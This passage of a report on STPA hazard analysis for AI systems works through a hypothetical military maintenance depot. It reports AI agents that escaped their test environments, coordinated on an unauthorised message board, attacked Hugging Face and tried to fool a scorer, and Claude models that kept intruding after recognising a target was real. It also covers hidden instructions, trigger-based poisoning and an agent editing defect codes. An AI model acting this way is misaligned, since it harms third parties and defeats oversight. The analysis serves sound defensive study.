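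| Grounding rule blocks an aircraft | Rule does not block a helicopter with a recorded crack | Rule blocks a sound aircraft | Block arrives after a crew has taken the helicopter | Rule lifts the block when the repair ends, before anyone inspects it |
| Contractor installs a new model | Contractor leaves a model with a known fault in service | New model reads blank inspection fields as "no defects found" | Contractor installs the model before its tests finish | Not applicable, because installation is a single act |

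Each entry is an unsafe control action. Under Rismani and colleagues' guideline, a full description names the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. "The agent ranks aircraft wrongly" is therefore incomplete. A tester can work out what to try from "The agent gives a low rank to a helicopter whose notes record a cracked blade, so that the helicopter waits unmarked."

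### Whether the list is complete

The four headings cover every way in which a given control action could be unsafe, but the table has rows only for actions that somebody put in the diagram. It therefore falls short of the "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss" promised in slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for engineers who run online services. For example, if squadrons can override a block in an emergency and the analysts don't know this, they will fill in every cell and still miss the most direct route to a crash.

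No other method can prove that its list is complete either, so it is more useful to compare how easily someone else could notice an omission. Rismani and colleagues argue that an explicit list makes omissions visible and open to challenge. At the depot, a squadron's operations officer could look at the diagram for ten minutes and notice that the override is missing, but would struggle to find that gap in the minutes of a brainstorming session. This helps a government buyer, provided that the contract gives the buyer the diagram as well as the final list of hazards.

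### From causes to requirements

In the last step, analysts work out why each unsafe control action might happen. Falzone and Treynor Sloss sort the possibilities into four groups, which the grounding rule can illustrate. Suppose it fails to keep a helicopter with a cracked blade on the ground:

1. The controller behaves incorrectly. The rule's list of safety-critical codes omits a new type of blade.
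2. The controller gets wrong feedback or none. A mechanic records the crack under the code for scratched paint.
3. The action never arrives. The rule sends the block while the scheduling program is offline.
4. The controlled process behaves incorrectly. The scheduling program receives the block but still shows the helicopter as available.

The third and fourth scenarios would survive any amount of work on the language model, or on the rule itself.

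The analysts then write safety requirements that rule these scenarios out or limit their harm. The table's blank-field entry leads to the requirement that "An aircraft stays blocked until a mechanic records a completed inspection, and a program outside the language model must treat a blank field as 'not inspected'." The entry about yesterday's order leads to the requirement that "Each repair order expires at midnight, and if any data source has failed since the last order, the supervisor receives an alert instead of a new list." Testers can check both requirements without knowing how the model works. The first also protects the depot from later models that misread the field in some other way.

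### What Google found, and at what cost

Google has used STPA since 2020 and has published more than most companies about the results, though nearly all of the evidence is its own. One of its cases involves the rightsizer, a program that reduces an internal service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than it has. In 2021, the rightsizer received bad feedback about one critical service, a usage figure far below the real one, and calculated a much smaller quota. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could stop a mistaken cut, but nobody was notified of this one, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect.

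Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that the rightsizer did exactly what its designers intended. Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to how it adjusted quotas, but understood less well how current usage was calculated. The system was also in a hazardous state for weeks before the outage, which gave the company time to prevent it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not establish that an STPA identified this scenario beforehand, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a test of it.

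A pilot study comes closer to a test. Simon Mylius describes it in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, drawing on a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas. Two Google engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service, not on AI. Falzone and Thomas conclude that the engineers' findings would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the analysis had been done beforehand. If part-time means half-time, the work took five person-months, slightly more than the outside reviewers spent on Google DeepMind's safety case.

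Five months of work by two engineers is little effort if the conclusion is right, but Google reached it in hindsight, after the incidents had shown which defects mattered. The reported result also had no comparison group, so two engineers using fault tree analysis for the same five months might have found some of the same defects.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google's later analyses took engineer-weeks each, and that Google found hundreds of scenarios before they could cause an outage. A lighter method may account for part of the reduction in effort. *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's podcast The Prodcast, discusses how the company is adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical and efficient for commercial software. A contractor that cites Google's effort figures should therefore have to explain which version of STPA it plans to use.

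Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, including fault trees and close relatives of FMEA, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They also report that in some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. Testing analysts this way is good because it removes hindsight. However, for some of these comparisons they refer readers to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops, where failures are less likely to appear. A fairer trial would give independent teams the same system and the same number of hours, and have someone outside the teams count the hazards they found.

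### Results that depend on the analyst

Such a trial would also have to control for skill. Google found that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure reliably, and that the right level of abstraction was especially hard to teach. At the depot, an analyst who draws "maintenance staff" as one box will miss a misunderstanding between the supervisor and the mechanics, while one who draws every program function will run out of time before reaching the squadrons. Google staff were still helping to teach the basics in March 2026, when *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) had workshop participants read a guide for on-call engineers and pick out the controllers, control actions and feedback.

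Even trained analysts differ in their judgements. Rismani and colleagues accept that analysts' values affect the outcome, and that the method allows analysts to include social factors but does not require it. They suggest that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, work on the same system and compare their lists. They also call for industry standards on what a good analysis looks like. A legal duty would need similar standards, because without them a contractor could model the system as just three components, fill in the table honestly and claim to have complied.

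### Three AI systems in development

Rismani and colleagues tested whether the method works for AI by analysing three real projects. Rismani did the analyses, checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and had her co-authors review the work.

| System | Type of AI | Who acts on the output | Main sources of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies, in the Netherlands | Linear regression | A clinician decides | A meeting with the project's developer and data scientist, and a published article |
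| Personalised insulin doses for people with diabetes, in Canada | Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and reward | The system adjusts the dose itself | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
| Images for video storyboards | Text-to-image generation | An artist decides what to use | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

The four steps still applied, but each needed some adaptation. Because a storyboard tool is unlikely to cause deaths, the list of losses was extended beyond death and injury to include poor performance and social harms, such as loss of privacy for the babies and of comfort and autonomy for the diabetic patients. Many of the unsafe control actions came from people, such as a data team that chooses the wrong clinical variables or developers who receive incomplete safety requirements shortly before a deadline.

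In the sepsis system, the analysts identified misdiagnosis by the clinician as a hazard, which an audit of the model could miss. The audit might find acceptable accuracy, yet a baby could still die because a clinician trusted an imperfect alert too much or misunderstood it. The analysis can also trace such a death to its causes. The training data may lack an important condition because nothing connects the data team with the model's developers, the training itself may be inadequate, or the clinician may not know what the alert means. Someone different is responsible for each cause, and a harm can have several causes at once.

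Rismani and colleagues added a class of loss scenario in which an AI system's capabilities change through retraining, updates or wider use and outpace its safeguards. They regard this class as unique to AI, which is too strong because updates also change conventional software. But the author of a conventional update usually knows which function it alters, whereas retraining can unintentionally change how a model treats blank fields. The method helps with such changes only if someone reopens the analysis. The depot's diagram would look the same before and after the new model arrived, so a rule that requires a new analysis only when the diagram changes would not cover the update.

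The three cases leave large gaps, because none involves an agent and three projects cannot represent all of AI. The researchers also compared STPA with FMEA on text-to-image models and found STPA more structured and better at capturing context, such as how a company organises its development. Like Leveson and Thomas, though, they went on to promote STPA.

### Opaque models without a fixed use

Developers in the case studies told the researchers that they had little insight into what their models had learned, and little control over it. This complicates STPA, because a full description of a controller includes how it makes decisions and its internal model of the process it controls. An analyst can ask a human supervisor about both, but nobody can yet describe them reliably for a large language model.

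The analysis can still proceed without them. The analysts assume that the model might rank the helicopter last for any reason, and then ask what would keep the aircraft on the ground. Rismani and colleagues similarly draw system boundaries around data collection, development and use, where people make decisions they can change, instead of around the model.

Even so, the last step, which looks for the causes of unsafe actions, is less informative when the decision is made by a model. A finding that the supervisor didn't see the defect leads directly to a better screen, but a finding that the model misjudged the crack leads only to more tests and more safeguards outside the model. If the depot wants the agent to do a job that has no outside safeguard, STPA will show that control is missing but won't provide a way to add it.

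A further objection is that analysts cannot list the losses from a general-purpose model, because people might use it for almost anything. This problem arose in the text-to-image case, where "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for anyone to tell whether a hazard could be controlled within it. The researchers narrowed the boundary to producing and publishing one kind of output, such as a storyboard for a video. Within that boundary, an artist could prevent the spread of false or harmful images by changing the prompt or declining to publish, and the platform's filters could block them.

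This reply works much better for a contractor than for a developer. The depot's contractor has one customer, one task and a known set of aircraft. A company that sells the same model to hospitals, banks and schools can't draw a separate diagram for each customer, and it doesn't know who reads the model's output. The objection therefore does little to weaken the case for a duty on contractors, but it is a reason to add a lighter duty on developers. The developer would at least have to tell the contractor which behaviours an update might have changed, so that the contractor could revisit the affected parts of its analysis.

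### An agent inside a frontier developer

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius narrowed the problem in a similar way when he applied STPA to a frontier developer. He analysed a single use of a model, taken from a hypothetical scenario that other researchers had published. In this scenario, an AI company lets an agent help with its own research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy, and subjects it to human and automated checks. The main worry is that confidential material will leave the company. Mylius had no access to a real developer's system.

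He listed six losses and 18 hazards, then analysed only one of each to keep the demonstration manageable. He took four unsafe control actions from a larger table and worked out how they might arise. The causes included software bugs, missing feedback, conflicting goals and human error. In one scenario, staff notice a serious problem but delay shutting the agent down because an important research task is unfinished, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. A capability evaluation would not reveal this, because the weakness is in the company's chain of command.

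Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and that developers could use it to check a safety case for gaps. He does not claim that only STPA could do this. His evidence for better coverage is limited because he compared his results with a sketch of a safety case. Its writers never intended it to be exhaustive, so he could be expected to find something it lacked. A better comparison would use a developer's real hazard list, but in their published frameworks developers mention only workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, with no systematic method.

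Mylius recorded no costs of his own and relies on Google's pilot and some general arguments: companies could reuse much of a diagram for other products, defects cost more to fix late in development, and a team can begin with the loss that worries it most. Beginning with one loss saves less than it appears to, because even a narrow analysis needs a detailed control structure first, as Mylius acknowledges.

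Even a small analysis can require dozens of scenarios. Rismani and colleagues suggest that a first diagram should have four or five control actions and that each unsafe control action usually has at least two to five loss scenarios. Five actions under four headings make 20 cells. If 15 of those cells describe a real danger, someone has to write and assess 30 to 75 scenarios. The control actions in Mylius's demonstration are numbered up to at least 24, which makes at least 96 cells.

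Critics may also object that STPA produces no probabilities. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best option for frontier AI, where data are sparse and the harm could be severe. A defence contractor would still need a probability level for each hazard to use the military standard's risk matrix. STPA fits better with the standard's software control categories, because the control structure records what the software controls and what else could stop a mistake.

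Mylius recommends a trial at a developer, where one or two people would analyse a single threat after a few weeks of training. They would record their hours and compare their findings with the hazards the company had already identified. This would supply the evidence on staff time and coverage that his demonstration lacks. Even if the trial found few new hazards, the company would still have a map of who can stop what. A related method called CAST uses the same kind of map to investigate accidents.

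### Analyses drafted by language models

Because the analysis takes so much work, analysts may want to give it to a language model. Mylius argues that STPA suits this better than open-ended brainstorming, because it breaks the job into small, well-defined questions and records how each answer connects to a loss. A reviewer can then check one answer at a time. He also cites Graydon and Lehman, who in 2025 examined proposals to have language models write safety arguments and concluded that such uses should be considered experimental until research shows they work. Mylius expects newer reasoning models to become more reliable.

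Researchers have since moved from proposals to tools and tests. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) applies language models to STPA itself, and *SAFARI* (2026) is an industrial benchmark for model-assisted hazard analysis and risk assessment. Benchmarks matter here because a fluent table with 96 full cells looks finished even when it is wrong. However, a benchmark can only measure how many known hazards a model finds, so it cannot account for hazards that its compilers also overlooked.

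The case studies suggest that a model is most likely to miss what design documents leave out. The insulin analysis drew on eight months of meetings, and the storyboard analysis on interviews and a workshop. One cause in the storyboard case was that an analyst had too little time to review the data before a launch. Companies rarely put such things in their design documents. A model given only those documents could fill in the depot's table quickly, but it would miss that the supervisor has two minutes to approve 60 aircraft.

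*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses errors made by tools that help with safety analysis, and argues that such tools are themselves relevant to safety. The researchers therefore built one and applied STPA to this class of tools, treating five things as controllers: the language model, a layer that validates its output, a voting mechanism, a gate that controls what leaves the tool, and the engineer on call.

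The same reasoning would help the depot's contractor decide which checks to trust. A validator can confirm that every unsafe control action is linked to a hazard, and a vote among several drafts can remove an odd answer. Neither check can recover information missing from the input. If the diagram lacks the squadrons' emergency override, all the drafts are likely to omit it too, so the vote would not reveal the omission.

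## Attackers and the system's own failures: the 2026 Hugging Face incident

At the depot, an intruder who deletes the word "crack" from a maintenance note and a mechanic who forgets to type it both leave a dangerous helicopter unmarked. The first hazard is adversary-caused, because its causal factors include a hostile person or organisation. The second is self-caused, because it arises from the system, its operators or its setting, with nobody hostile involved. Companies usually give attacks to a security team and failures to safety engineers. In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI had an incident that was not clearly the responsibility of either team.

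### The test and the attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure their full capabilities, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards used in its public products.

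According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed such messages and unauthorised internet access. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know the extent of this behaviour, and the tests resumed on 8 July. Over the next few days, agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. After an alert at OpenAI on 19 July, the company linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

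Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, then spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

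The explanation of the agents' motive changed over the summer. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the models were trying to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the program that scored the test. Many agents had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the flag. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for clues about how to fool the scorer. The scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

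This difference affects the choice of mitigation. Hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have them, but removing the impossible tasks might do much more. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

The outside investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier events in training and OpenAI's planned repairs. The investigators took no payment and had over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their findings, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. The agents' messages and written reasoning are good evidence of what the agents were working on, but they are not enough to establish why training produced models that behaved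 this way. On that question, OpenAI points to a training run that contributed to the research model, in which complex cheating became more common and the training process rewarded it.

OpenAI is building more isolated test environments and has further restricted internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. New training rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken and teaches them to distrust instructions from agents without authority. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

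OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors.

### An attack for one company and a malfunction for the other

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers throughout to an "attacker". The company closed the weaknesses, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It wondered whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one, which suggests that it expected a person or group to be behind the agents.

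For OpenAI there was no such person. Its own agents had gone far beyond the task its staff had set, so the hazard was self-caused under the definitions above. That label would not have helped Hugging Face in July, when it had to remove a capable intruder from its servers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for people who defend networks, argues that the operator used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy. The defences it recommends, such as narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, work the same way against a human or a model.

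The incident also complicates the control diagrams used in STPA. Hugging Face could not control OpenAI's agents and would have had to treat them as part of a hostile environment. OpenAI could control them, but an analyst there might have drawn the system's boundary around the test machines and left out every other company on the internet.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation company had left the connection open.

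Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it concedes that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration, but for the three organisations they were intrusions.

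Anthropic's description fits some runs better than others. In one incident, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. In the four runs that affected one company, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and continued, twice reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. Closing the connection would have prevented all six intrusions, but it would not have changed the model's tendency to continue. A hazard analysis can record both the open connection and the model's behaviour as causes without deciding which was the main one.

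### Four ways to draw the line

A contractor still has to decide who will analyse what, and researchers have proposed several tests for separating safety from security. Five problems at the depot show how well each one works:

- In a random error, a failing memory chip changes a defect code.
- In a case of misuse by an authorised user, a squadron's planner marks all of his aircraft as urgent so that mechanics repair them first.
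- With poisoned training data, a hostile insider alters old repair records, and the model learns that gearbox vibration is harmless.
- With instructions hidden in a document, a supplier's bulletin contains text that human readers can't see, which tells the agent to rank certain aircraft last.
- In a case where the agent exceeds its task, it is supposed to keep more aircraft flyable and changes a defect code itself, which lifts the block on a helicopter.

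| Problem | Did someone intend harm? | Where did the cause originate? | Who suffers? | What would prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | No | Inside the system | The helicopter's crew | A check that detects changed data |
| Misuse by an authorised user | Probably not, though he broke the rules on purpose | A trusted person inside the organisation | A crew whose aircraft waits too long | A second approval for urgent requests |
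| Poisoned training data | Yes | Outside the model, perhaps years earlier | The helicopter's crew | Checks on the origin of the data |
| Instructions hidden in a document | Yes, if someone planted them | Outside text and a weakness in the model | The helicopter's crew | A design that keeps documents from giving orders |
| Agent exceeds its task | No person did | Inside the system | The helicopter's crew | No permission for the agent to edit defect codes |

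Intent is the most familiar test for distinguishing an attack from a system's own failure. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. It uses the example of a message that may arrive corrupted. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will usually expose damage caused by random noise. Someone who changes the message on purpose can recompute the checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

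This test is easy to apply to the memory chip and the poisoned records, but not to the planner, who meant to jump the queue and never thought about a crash. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar grey area, in which casual users feed a system harmful input out of curiosity or for fun. Intent may also be unknown when somebody has to act, as it was for Hugging Face in mid-July, and it matters most afterwards, to police and courts.

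The origin of the cause is often easier to establish. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that whether a constraint counts as safety or security depends on the source of risk being considered, not on its wording. For example, the rule "nobody may lift a block without a completed inspection" protects against both a careless mechanic and an intruder.

But a cause can lie both outside and inside the system. Suppose a genuine bulletin tells mechanics to disregard earlier inspection priorities, and the agent takes this as an instruction to itself. The result could be the same as with a planted bulletin. In both cases, the text comes from outside, and the agent's failure to separate information from orders is internal. Lin and colleagues classify hidden instructions as a security matter, but they also describe an overly trusting model as a safety flaw that makes such attacks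 easier.

Poisoned data can also be either an attack or an accident. The model could learn that vibration is harmless from the depot's real history or from data a saboteur planted, and the saboteur need not be anywhere near the depot when the model ranks a helicopter. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, avoids having to separate the two cases by defining "AI corruption" as manipulation that is either deliberate or unintentional. It also warns that some poisoned models misbehave only when the attacker supplies a trigger, and that nobody can test every possible trigger. Good results in ordinary tests are therefore weaker evidence against sabotage than against honest mistakes in the data.

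Khlaaf, like Qi and colleagues, distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety protects the surroundings from the system, and security protects the system from its surroundings. At the depot, all five problems count as safety problems under this test, because each could kill a crew. The test is therefore a poor way to divide the work but a good way to decide what the analysis must cover, since the contractor cannot use it to justify leaving out sabotage.

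Security specialists have a reason to care about an attack even when it hurts nobody outside the system. Qi and colleagues discuss tricks that get a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb. Critics point out that the answers are often naive and impractical, but the chatbot's safeguard has still failed, and the same failure could be far worse in a more capable model. Likewise, if a depot red team gets the agent to change the order of two paint jobs, the contractor should record it even if the change is harmless.

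The last test is which control would prevent the harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, groups safety with robustness because they share defences such as enforced constraints, and security with privacy because they share access policies, encryption and monitoring. A practical advantage is that each problem goes to people who can fix it. Under this test, the security team would handle the agent that edits defect codes, because the remedy is to remove a permission, even though nobody has attacked the depot.

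Some controls work against both attackers and the system's own failures. A code with a secret key can detect data corrupted by a faulty memory chip as well as data altered by an intruder, so the choice of control doesn't always show which team should handle a hazard. The contractor would do best to use the direction of the harm to decide which hazards to list, and the available controls to decide who works on each one. It can record intent where known, but it shouldn't need to know the intent before acting.

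### One list of hazards with separate causes

The depot can therefore keep a single list of hazards and separate the causes under each one. The entry for a helicopter with a cracked blade that nobody has marked as grounded might look like this:

| Cause | Kind | How analysts judge the likelihood | First mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic forgets to record the crack | Self-caused | Error rates from past inspections | A required field in the inspection form |
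| Program cuts off long notes | Self-caused | Tests with long notes | Block the note and alert the supervisor |
| Agent edits the defect code | Self-caused | Tests that tempt the agent to do so | Remove its permission to edit codes |
| Intruder deletes the record | Adversary-caused | The access, skill and time an intruder would need | A second copy that no single account can change |
| Bulletin contains hidden instructions | Adversary-caused | Attempts by a red team | Keep bulletins away from the ranking task |

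Inspecting the blades before every flight would protect against all five causes. Two separate teams might each judge the inspection too expensive for the few causes on their own list. With a shared list, the depot can compare the cost of the inspection with its whole benefit.

The shared list also shows which safety measures attackers could turn against the depot. An intruder who enters false crack reports could use the grounding rule to keep an entire squadron from flying, which is one of the losses the depot set out to avoid. A safety engineer might list the rule only as a mitigation, and a security engineer whose analysis starts with data theft might never consider it.

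Several recent papers use a similar structure. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, separates five ways risk can enter an agent's work from seven kinds of harm, giving 35 combinations. Risks that enter in different ways can lead to the same harm, and a single way in can lead to several harms. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) treats safety as the wider goal of preventing unacceptable outcomes "whether accidental or adversarial", and security as protection against hostile compromise. Khlaaf likewise lets analysts treat a threat as a type of hazard and include security work in a larger safety assessment.

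Analysts may neglect whichever they know less about, attacks or the system's own failures. Qi and colleagues searched the technical report for one language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of the model's own security. Research on agents covers both subjects, but usually in separate papers. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) sorted 61 papers on agent safety and found 23 on functional failures, 29 on attacks and only nine on both. It warns that covering one does not count as covering the other, because the two fields use different methods and arguments. The depot's contract could require a safety engineer and a security engineer to review every hazard, and to explain any entry that lists only failures or only attacks as causes.

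Secrecy is another difficulty, because a complete account of how an intruder could hide a cracked blade would help intruders. Qi and colleagues recall that the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety technology with other countries than nuclear security technology, because details of its security technology could expose its own weak points. The depot could keep the steps of an attack in a restricted file, while the shared entry would record only that the attack exists, which mitigations address it and who is responsible.

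Labelling an incident an attack may also affect who pays for the harm. In the United States, according to Qi and colleagues, a company that installed no safeguards could be liable when its model fails and causes harm. If the company followed best practice and users deliberately defeated the safeguards, a court might find that the users had broken the causal link between the company and the harm. They stress that the law here is unsettled. Even so, a contractor has a financial reason to describe a doubtful incident as an attack. It has a second reason because the military standard counts only unintentional harm as a mishap. If the duty to analyze depended on the hazard rather than the label, the contractor would have to do the same analysis either way, and courts could decide compensation separately.

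### Estimating how often an attacker will try

The causes on the list still need different estimates of likelihood. If mechanics forget one crack in 500 and nothing about their work changes, the depot can expect about two omissions in the next 1,000 cracks. Past failures are a reasonable guide here because a forgetful mechanic, unlike an attacker, does not study the depot's defences and adjust. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times might occur every time if an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it.

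They describe the difference as one between two mathematical problems. To reduce accidents, a designer chooses the design *d* with the lowest average loss:

minimise over *d*: E[*L*(*d*, *x*)]

Here *x* is a situation that arises in ordinary use, *L* is the loss it causes under that design, and E is the average over all such situations, weighted by how often they arise. Against an attacker, the designer prepares for the most harmful action *a* that the attacker could choose:

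minimise over *d*: max over *a* of *L*(*d*, *a*)

Suppose one design of the depot's software misreads one note in 10,000 at random, while another misreads only one in 100,000 but always fails on a particular phrase. The second is better against accidents but worse against an attacker who knows the phrase. Planning for the literal worst case is too demanding, however, so analysts have to assume some limit on the attacker's resources, because an attacker with unlimited time and money could defeat almost anything.

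The contrast with accidents is also less sharp for AI than for hardware. Analysts can use measured frequencies for memory chips and forgetful mechanics, but the military standard does not assign a failure probability to software, and a trained model may behave differently after every update. Agents weaken the contrast further because they can search for a way around an obstacle. OpenAI found that some agents turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort on their tasks. When an agent exceeds its task, the failure originates in the system itself, but analysts should estimate the agent's chances of escaping a control as they would an attacker's.

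Frequencies are also harder to estimate when agents share discoveries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 10,000 would find an unauthorised way to communicate. Among 30,000 independent agents, an analyst would expect three such discoveries. But Wijk and colleagues describe how one agent set up the main message board and more than 50 others joined within hours. An analyst who measured the rate only on agents working alone would have missed this.

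Security planners have often used a formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

American agencies used methods based on the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence" to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorism. Threat is the chance that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that such methods can misdirect the money spent on defence.

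One of his reasons is that attackers respond to defences. Suppose an attacker could reach the depot's agent through supplier bulletins or mechanics' accounts. The yearly chance of an attempt is 0.6 through bulletins and 0.2 through accounts. Half of all attempts succeed, and each success destroys one helicopter. The formula gives an expected yearly loss of 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.30 helicopters through bulletins and 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.10 through accounts, or 0.40 in total.

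The depot spends its whole budget on screening bulletins and cuts the success rate there to 0.1. The formula now gives an expected loss of 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. But if the attacker notices the screening and uses only the accounts, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, the same as before.

Cox also objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. A second depot might have staff watching its network in only half the months of the year. In the other months, the chance of an attempt and the chance of success are both 0.8, because the attacker knows when nobody is watching. In the watched months, both are 0.2. Each chance averages 0.5 over the year, so the formula gives 0.25 successful attacks a month. The true average is (0.64 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.34. A third depot where both chances are always 0.55 scores about 0.30, so the formula wrongly ranks it as more dangerous than the second.

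Cox's alternative is a two-level model. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes him as saying that the defender "predicts attacker's best response" and then chooses a defence with that response in mind. If the first depot could use the same budget to cut the success rate on both routes to 0.25, the attacker would gain nothing by switching, and the expected loss would fall to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The model depends on knowing what the attacker wants and can see, so an analyst who assumed that OpenAI's agents wanted the answers would have predicted the wrong moves.

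The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was more favorable to the three terms, finding that risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence is a suitable framework for breaking risk into parts. This is compatible with much of Cox's criticism, since the function need not multiply the terms. The depot can use them as headings for its questions about each attack without multiplying them.

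### How engineers combine the two analyses

STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson developed from STPA, doesn't require an estimate of the threat. Analysts follow the same steps as for accidents, but also ask how somebody could deliberately bring about each cause they identify. For the depot's grounding rule, they would already have asked what happens if the list of safety-critical codes omits a new type of blade. They would now also ask who could remove a code from that list and whether anyone would notice.

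Young and Leveson argue mainly that defenders can control the state of their own system but not who decides to attack it. An analysis that begins with known attackers may overlook a weakness that none of them has used yet. An unfamiliar attacker makes less difference if the analysis begins with the unmarked helicopter. That starting point would also have suited OpenAI's tests, where the skilled opponent was the system under test.

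Like STPA, STPA-Sec can't find a route that nobody has drawn in the control diagram, and it doesn't rank the scenarios it finds. It also needs people who know how attacks work, because the diagram won't show that a particular version of a program has a flaw. If the analysts list only deaths and damaged aircraft as losses, they will miss the theft of the depot's records.

Car makers use separate but linked standards for safety and cybersecurity. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It grades a hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often drivers are in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and whether they could still avoid that harm. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. It uses the feasibility of an attack instead of a failure rate, and analysts can judge feasibility from the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, access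 and equipment that the attack would take. Those factors put a practical limit on the worst case. The cybersecurity analysis must consider injury among the consequences of an attack, and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to keep communication open between their safety and cybersecurity staff.

Neither standard fits a car that works as designed and has no attacker but still misjudges the road. The industry wrote a third, ISO 21448, for hazards caused by a function that isn't good enough for the conditions or by a driver's foreseeable misuse. An AI agent that exceeds its task is closer to these hazards than to a broken part or a break-in, so having one standard for safety and another for security could leave it out.

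Aircraft makers divide the work similarly. Guidelines from SAE International, including ARP4761, describe how to assess failures, and RTCA's DO-326A describes a process for addressing deliberate, unauthorised electronic interference. The safety assessment identifies which failures would endanger the aircraft and how badly, and security analysts then ask whether an attacker could cause them.

Security teams also have to tell the safety engineers what they find. Suppose the depot's security team discovers that one stolen password is enough to delete an inspection record. Since the supervisor and the grounding rule both rely on that record, the safety engineers have to grade the hazard again.

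## Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX: company hazard analyses that failed

The manufacturers of the Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX had already examined the hazards that later killed people. BAE Systems listed the danger of fire on the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, but left it unresolved. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Boeing considered what would happen if a flight-control function on its 737 MAX airliner activated when it should not have, and concluded that pilots would cope. Two of the airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Nobody attacked any of these aircraft, so the cases are evidence about ordinary safety analysis and the people who were supposed to check it.

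### The fire hazard on the Nimrod

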